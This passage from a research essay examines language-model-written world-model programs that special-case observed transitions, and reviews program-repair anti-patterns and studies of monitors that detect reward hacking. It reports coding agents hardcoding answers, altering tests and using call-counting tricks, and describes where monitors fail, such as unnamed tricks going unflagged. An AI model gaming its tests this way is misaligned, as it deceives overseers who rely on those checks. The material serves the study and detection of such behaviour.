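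The normal drawing function receives only the program's internal state. If the coding agent can't explain some visual detail, it may use a separate function, `apply_render_overrides`. This function also receives the level, the attempt and the step number, so it can change one frame of one attempt. A patch for the jump in the room, at step 41 of the first attempt, could look like this.

```python
def apply_render_overrides(frame, state, level_index,
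                           attempt_index, step_count):
    if (level_index, attempt_index, step_count) == (1, 1, 41):
        frame[2, 7] = TILE      # remove the agent from (7, 2)
        frame[7, 2] = AGENT     # draw it at (2, 7)
    return frame
```

The frame now matches, but the verifier prints a warning whenever a patch changes a frame. The prompt tells the coding agent to treat the warning as "unresolved modeling debt" and a likely clue to the puzzle. According to the prompt, every patch is temporary and shows that the model still lacks a real mechanic, an object's identity, a hidden variable or a rule about what the screen displays. The prompt also forbids game logic in the hook.

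The patch also hides the jump poorly. The verifier carries the internal state forward from the start of the attempt, and in that state the agent is still at (7, 2). If the agent's next move is to the right, the program draws it at (8, 2) while the real screen shows it at (3, 7). Every later frame would need its own patch and cause its own warning, whereas a purely visual oddity, such as a cell that flashes once, needs only one patch.

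The hook covers only drawing. A state guard in the function that computes transitions passes replay without a warning, even though the prompt tells the coding agent to avoid hardcoding there. The controller also doesn't require the coding agent to run the verifier or respond to its warnings. Rodionov doesn't report how often the agents used the hook or how many patches remained when a game ended.

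The same idea could cover transitions. The program could keep exceptions to its movement rules in a separate list, and the verifier could print each exception with its support. The planner could then avoid routes that depend on these exceptions. A language model could still write a special case outside the list, so static checks would still be necessary.

### Evidence from program repair

The papers on WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS, PatchWorld, PoE-World and the ARC-AGI-3 agents report accuracy, planning results or game scores, but not how often special cases occur. As a result, there is no measurement of how well these checks would work on dynamics programs. The closest evidence comes from automatic program repair, where researchers have tried for a decade to separate correct patches from ones that only pass the tests.

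Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, inspected patches from two repair systems, GenProg and SPR, and found 14 features that were common in wrong patches and almost absent from correct ones. They condensed these into seven forbidden edits, which they call anti-patterns. Five are deletions, such as removing an if-statement or a return. One produces a condition that is always true or always false. The last inserts an early return, as in a patch that checks for the failing test and returns its expected output, which is the same form as the state guard.

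Adding the rules to SPR reduced the number of patches it produced for 49 real bugs in four widely used C programs from 87 to 54. All 33 removed patches were wrong, but there could be no false alarms in this test because neither repair system had produced a correct patch for any of these bugs. The rules missed the other 54 wrong patches, more than half of the total. On another set of bugs, where some patches were correct, GenProg lost one of its three correct repairs because the fix involved deleting an if-statement. SPR gained one, from 12 to 13.

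Tan and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that banned all deletion. GenProg then sometimes inserted an early return that skipped many lines, which had much the same effect as deleting them. Banning coordinates in guards could fail in the same way if the language model moved the jump into a table instead.

Later studies tested the anti-patterns on other patches. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) found that they rejected 28 of 139 patches, and that 27 of those 28 were wrong. *APPT* (2023) found that 85.5% of the patches they rejected were wrong, but that they caught only 33.5% of all the wrong patches. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) reports that they made one repair system lose up to 9.3% of its correct patches, but also helped it rank more correct patches first. A patch that the anti-patterns reject is therefore usually wrong, but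 passing them is only weak evidence that a patch is correct.

The rules can't be applied unchanged to dynamics programs. The program for the room handles walls and the crate with early returns, and all three repairs for the jump add another early return. A ban on early returns would reject the type guard along with the state guard. A useful anti-pattern would have to depend on what the condition tests.

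The size of a change does not reliably separate wrong patches from correct ones. In the 2017 study, a threshold on textual distance from the original code that rejected 56.3% of the wrong patches would also have rejected at least 66.7% of the correct ones. *Attention* (2022) tested similar measures on larger sets of patches and found that they recognized only 5% to 20% of correct patches as correct. Running new tests works better. In the *APPT* comparison, automatically generated tests caught 53.5% of wrong patches, and 99.1% of the patches they rejected were wrong. But those tests need a correct reference program to supply the expected outputs, and for an unfamiliar game the only such reference is the game itself.

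### Language models as reviewers

Recent studies use language models to detect code that games its tests, often by special-casing them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this approach with held-out tests. They gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems, let them read and edit the test files, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. A human then examined everything that any of the automatic methods flagged.

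Across three commercial coding agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, a term that covers hardcoded answers and altered tests. Three used a heuristic that worked only for some inputs, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. By the paper's breakdown, the hidden tests missed another seven hacks. Three of these had already failed the visible tests, so a repair loop would have rejected them, but the other four passed both sets. Claude Code also wrote three heuristic solutions that passed both sets.

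The language-model reviewers saw only the problem statement and the final code. They were prompted to check whether the code reads the test files, returns fixed outputs for known inputs, or recognizes test cases by a pattern. GPT-5 raised false alarms on 1% of submissions and missed two of the confirmed cases (16.7%). Both came from one problem with an incorrect test, which the reviewers had not seen. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed nothing, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. The much older GPT-3.5 missed six cases. The human examined only flagged submissions, though, so a hack that every method missed would count as honest code.

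Static checks can falsely flag code as special-casing. One solution by Claude computed the correct result, then compared it with a list of numbers such as 3065193916293.725 and printed the matching one. It used the list only to choose the number of decimal places, which the tests specified arbitrarily. But the list looks like memorized answers, and its constants occur in the tests and nowhere else.

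Reviewers do worse on larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) ran language-model monitors on the programs that had passed its contradictory tests. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating attempts on single-file problems but only 42% to 65% in projects with many files. One of the tricks was a function that counts its own calls to return different results for the same input, much like a dynamics program that uses a step counter as a hidden variable. Gabor and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5 reviewed more complex tasks. It again missed 16.7% of cases, but its false alarm rate was 4.6%.

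Comparing candidate programs seems to make special cases easier to find. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of them harmless. The score was macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over the two classes. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it saw several together. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50%, so the isolated judgments were no better than chance. The sessions were deliberately subtle, and newer models have come out since, but the improvement suggests showing a reviewer several programs that fit the same record, because a state guard is easier to notice next to a type guard.

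All of these reviewers could compare the code with a written task, but a reviewer of the room's program has only the record of observed transitions. The published detection rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for dynamics programs. Giving the reviewer the support of each branch and the results of mirror tests, along with the record, would partly make up for this.

But extra evidence doesn't always improve the judgment. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied an agent that had to match orders with delivery records and could inflate its score by dropping orders from the task or marking them complete without evidence. Replaying each episode showed which agents had cheated and which had just made mistakes. The monitors in the table received the full log and a summary of each suspicious change.

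| Checker | Cheating attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt naming the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Script with two rules | 14 | 1 |

When the prompt named the two tricks, adding the summary raised the number of attempts the smaller model caught from 10 to 13, but it also raised false alarms from 10 to 20. The script's two rules are the same definitions that Kezendirane used to label the attempts, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Still, a static check for coordinates in guards would work the same way, and it takes little compute and is reliable for the forms that someone has thought to list.

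Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts named, in which the agent inflated its score by completing orders that weren't part of the task. Gemini usually described the agent's actions accurately but flagged none of the 5 episodes, nor any of 25 new ones. The smaller model flagged all 25 when given the full log, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A reviewer of a dynamics program could make the same mistake as Gemini, correctly explaining that a branch sends the agent from (7, 1) to (2, 7) without asking why the rule should depend on the agent's position.

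## Whether special-cased code is still readable

A reviewer can describe a branch correctly without noticing that it memorizes one event. This is a problem for one of the main arguments for writing world models as code, that people can read them. Khan and colleagues say such research aims for models that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". Schwoebel and colleagues contrast their human-readable programs with neural networks, whose weights "you cannot inspect, edit, or audit". According to *Mind-Studio*, its generated programs "expose the rules used to produce each transition", which assumes that the programs contain rules.

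The reader can be a coding agent as well as a person. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a readable world model as one that coding agents can examine and reason about. The readable model in that paper is the environment's own source code, which contains the true rules. A program that a language model wrote from recorded transitions may not contain them.

### Three senses of "readable"

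In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that researchers use the word "interpretable" for several different properties, two of which apply to dynamics programs. A model is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, such as a decision-tree node that selects patients with blood pressure over 150. It is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this can refer to the whole model or to a single prediction, since a huge decision tree may need only a few steps for any one input. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a long list of rules can be harder to understand than a small neural network.

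Readers of a dynamics program usually also expect the code to give the reason for what happens. Lipton warns that the associations a model learns may not reflect causes. Elsewhere, in discussing the use of models in new settings, he describes one that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was true in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The pattern was easy to read, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

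The three senses come apart in the 10 by 10 room.

| Program | Each part makes sense | A person can run it in the head | It gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules with the type guard | yes | yes | yes |
| General rules with one state guard | yes | yes | not for the jump |
| 200 memorized branches | yes | only for recorded steps | no |
| Hundreds of weighted rules | yes, apart from the weights | no | often |

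### Two hundred memorized branches

Suppose a language model gives each of 200 recorded transitions its own branch. One of them covers a push of the crate.

```python
    if (x, y) == (3, 4) and state["crate"] == (4, 4) and action == "right":
        return {**state, "agent": (4, 4), "crate": (5, 4)}
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can explain this branch, so the program is decomposable. But the program has 400 lines of branches and 1,800 separate values, which is too much for anyone to hold in mind, while the version with the type guard has 16 lines.

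A reader can easily reproduce one recorded prediction, perhaps more easily than with the general program. They search for the agent's position, find the branch and copy the result without doing any arithmetic. However, the branches cover only 200 of about 16,000 combinations of agent position, crate position and action, or 1.2%. For any other combination, the reader has to check that none of the 200 branch conditions applies.

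The code also doesn't explain why the crate moves. A reader will probably assume that the agent pushes it, because the agent moves into the crate's cell. This is how the room works, but the program doesn't predict the same push one row lower.

Readers can also infer the wrong reason for a special case. One of the guards for the door at (9, 4) blocks the agent unless the crate is at (4, 6). The guard is short and clear, and it passes exact replay. A reader would naturally conclude that the crate holds down a hidden button, but the agent had just happened to move the crate between its two attempts. An agent that acted on this conclusion would waste moves pushing the crate into place on the next attempt without opening the door.

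Even decomposability depends on what the state contains, because Lipton requires the inputs to be understandable too. The screens in ARC-AGI-3 are 64 by 64 grids of numbered colours. A branch that tests whether cell (37, 12) has colour 9 means little to a reader who doesn't know which object is there.

General rules can also be hard to trace mentally if there are enough of them. The model of Montezuma's Revenge by Piriyakulkij and colleagues has more than 4,000 lines. Each rule is clear, but predicting one attribute can mean combining many of them by weight. The weights are also hard to interpret separately. In Lipton's example of a linear model, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and illness. Similarly, the state guard's weight depended on which other rules were in the model.

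### Predicting, correcting and summarizing

A reader of the general program can look at the map of a second room and predict where the crate will stop and which tile will teleport the agent. With the 200 branches, the reader can only work out which old coordinates happen to match, which predicts what the program will output but not what will happen in the room. Some of those branches will still run. If (4, 4) is a wall in the new room, a branch that recorded a step onto that cell will move the agent into the wall.

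Correcting the program also takes longer. Suppose the teleporter in a later version of the room leads to (3, 7) instead of (2, 7). The type guard needs one edit to the partner table, and the cell guard needs one edit to its branch. Four state guards need four edits, and branches that memorize the whole state could need up to 248. If someone misses one, the program will be wrong only for that combination, so the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

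Courtis and colleagues measured how much work such corrections take when a language model makes them. They changed the rules of one ARC-AGI-3 game and had the model update programs with different structures. When they changed a single mechanic, the model edited the fewest definitions and needed the fewest repair rounds in programs that kept typed objects but computed interactions in a shared function. The other programs either used one undivided function or put a separate set of rules inside each object type. When new levels introduced new mechanics, all the structures required similar amounts of work. The study shows that a program's organization affects how hard it is to correct, but it did not count special cases, so it does not show how much work memorized branches add.

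An error from a special case can also end up in a model's weights, where nobody can read it. Schwoebel and colleagues train language models on examples generated by their programs, so a wrong prediction from a special case would become a wrong training label. In one experiment, a model trained on 128 small list-processing tasks reached 40% on 60 new tasks, compared with 6% when the researchers corrupted the labels. A few special cases would do less damage than deliberate corruption, but a search for coordinates can't find the resulting errors in the weights.

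Many readers will see only a summary of the program. In the system by Lehmann and colleagues, one agent can write and test the program while another plays the game and receives a report. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the playing agent followed 634 of the builder's 644 recommended first actions and completed every game, so relying on the builder was mostly justified. With Claude Opus 4.8, it followed 35 of 68.

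A summary can easily add things that aren't in the code. A language model might summarize the state guard as "the coloured tile sends the agent to (2, 7)". That is true of the room, but the program predicts the jump only when the agent enters from above. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) includes an example of a summary that adds purposes. The program plays a strategy game and contains only commands to train units, build, gather resources and attack. GPT-4's summary describes the workers as the backbone of the army and a robust base as the strategy's aim.

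To check such summaries, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on generating job-scheduling programs, suggests requiring an explanation to mention only concepts that appear in the program. This would catch the summary of the state guard, which mentions a tile when the branch doesn't. It wouldn't catch "the way out at (9, 4) stays blocked until the crate is at (4, 6)", which describes the guard accurately but is wrong about the cause.

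*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses altered copies of a program, only some of which behave like the original. A language model explains each copy and then judges whether the explanation also fits the original. If the model accepts an explanation of a copy that behaves differently, its explanations are probably unreliable. In the room, an explanation of the cell guard should not fit the state guard.

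Agents can also keep a better record of their reasons beside the code. Courtis and colleagues have their agents keep notes on the observations behind each hypothesis, rejected explanations and open questions. Early in a game, agents with these notes needed fewer actions, repair rounds and tokens than agents without them. For the state guard, a useful note would be "seen once, from above; other sides not tried".

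### In defence of special cases

A table of 200 transitions is still easier to inspect than a neural network that has memorized them. The reader can count the entries and see that the table has no basis for predicting anything else. A network gives a prediction for every state, and the reader can't tell from its weights which predictions are based on observed transitions.

A narrow guard can also stay closer to the evidence. The state guard covers only the one way of entering the tile that the agent has seen, while the type guard makes predictions about directions and rooms that nobody has tried. But when the state guard doesn't apply, the walking rule predicts an ordinary step onto (7, 2), and nothing in the code marks this prediction as doubtful.

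The programs of Lehmann and colleagues can mark parts of a predicted screen as unknown. To stop programs from passing by leaving everything unknown, the checker reports how much of the screen they predict. In the version with automatic repair, it requests a new program if this coverage falls below 75%. The share of transitions with unknown cells ranged from 0.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.8% when a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent both played and wrote the program. In the room, one line that returned "unknown" for any other entry into (7, 2) would show the limits of the evidence.

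Supporters of code also point out that it can be tested. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), in which language models propose programs for classification tasks, mentions unit tests, stress tests on unusual inputs and later editing. Neural networks can be run on test inputs too, but code has stronger advantages: a person can search a program for a coordinate, delete one branch and see which predictions change. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest using ideas from software testing to guide exploration. For example, an agent could choose actions that run branches with little supporting data.

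A later rewrite can replace special cases with a rule. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, GPT-5 tried to infer a hidden property of 100-digit numbers from 100 labelled examples. It began with rules about even digits and digit sums, moved on to remainders after division, and ended with a standard test for prime numbers. But the model already knew about primes, so this is weak evidence that it would discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. The 200 branches contain only what is in the record, so they don't make the rule easier to discover later. They may even delay its discovery, because an agent whose program passes exact replay has no reason to look again.

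### Scoring readability with language models

Bashir and colleagues tried to measure readability without human readers. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The score is how similarly the original and the best of five rebuilt programs behave. Ten ordinary C programs all scored 1.0, while deliberately unreadable versions, taken from winning entries in a contest for such code, all scored 0.

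They then took programs for the strategy game and added lines that had no effect on behaviour. The table gives the share of game states in which the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 synthesized programs | 94.5% | 86.6% (10 lines) | 73.2% (23 lines) |
| 10 programs written by people | 98% | 92% (38 lines) | 85% (71 lines) |

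A randomly chosen program from the same synthesized set matched the original in 73.3% of states, so with 23 useless lines, the explanation helped no more than picking another program at random. Branches left over from earlier repairs are similar, since they also make the code longer without changing any prediction.

The method could give a misleading result for memorized transitions. GPT-4 might describe the 200 branches as an agent walking around and pushing a crate. The second copy would then write a general program, which would match the original on all 200 recorded transitions and score 1.0. Only a test on other states would show that the two programs differ.

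Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than the program's intended users, and that studies with people remain the gold standard. Language models' ratings can also differ from people's. In one case in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), GPT-4o gave a long, step-by-step code summary 5 out of 5, while human judges gave it 2.75.

### Program size and studies with people

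Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured proxies for Lipton's two kinds of simulatability in about 40,000 policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions. Running time represents the effort of following one decision, and file size represents the effort of reading the whole policy. The measurements made sense only after they wrote out each policy as step-by-step Python. Before that, small and large policies of the same type looked almost equally readable because library calls hid the calculations. A one-line lookup would hide a table of memorized transitions in the same way, so a fair measurement has to include the table.

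Researchers who want people to follow a model usually limit its size. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine items for human understanding, which deep trees far exceed. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits its programs to a depth of four. After ten surprises, an ordinary step in the room would pass ten state guards as well as the checks for walls and the crate. A reader can skip guards that obviously don't match, so the limit is only a rough guide.

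*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested whether people could work out a model's output for a given input, and then how the output would change if the input changed. Participants could do this for decision trees and logistic regression but not for neural networks. The networks also needed more operations, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of model type. For special-cased code, the question about changed inputs is more useful, because a person can copy a memorized answer without understanding the code.

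Other studies asked people about policies:

- *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy was the most interpretable. The instructions told them that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so the answers mainly reflect first impressions.
- In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), people with basic programming knowledge improved generated programs by editing up to five statements. This is closer to what a dynamics program's reader would have to do.
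- *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that people with more computer science experience did better with programs than with one of the text explanations. Readability therefore depends on the reader too.

These results may not carry over, because a policy determines what an agent does, whereas a dynamics program predicts how the world responds. No study seems to have tested how well people understand a dynamics program written by a language model. The closest is an audit in which Lehmann and colleagues compared one generated program of 1,319 lines with the game's 2,060 lines of source code. They had the true rules to check against, which someone reading a model of an unfamiliar environment would not have.

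A short program is easier to read but may model the environment incorrectly. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge was a small fraction of the length of the 4,000-line model, but it missed how platforms and ladders restrict movement.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked participants multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. Researchers could adapt this format to the room by showing participants the version with the state guard and asking what happens when the agent enters the tile from the left. They would need to score each answer against both the program and the real room, because someone who answered (2, 7) would have misread the program but understood the room.
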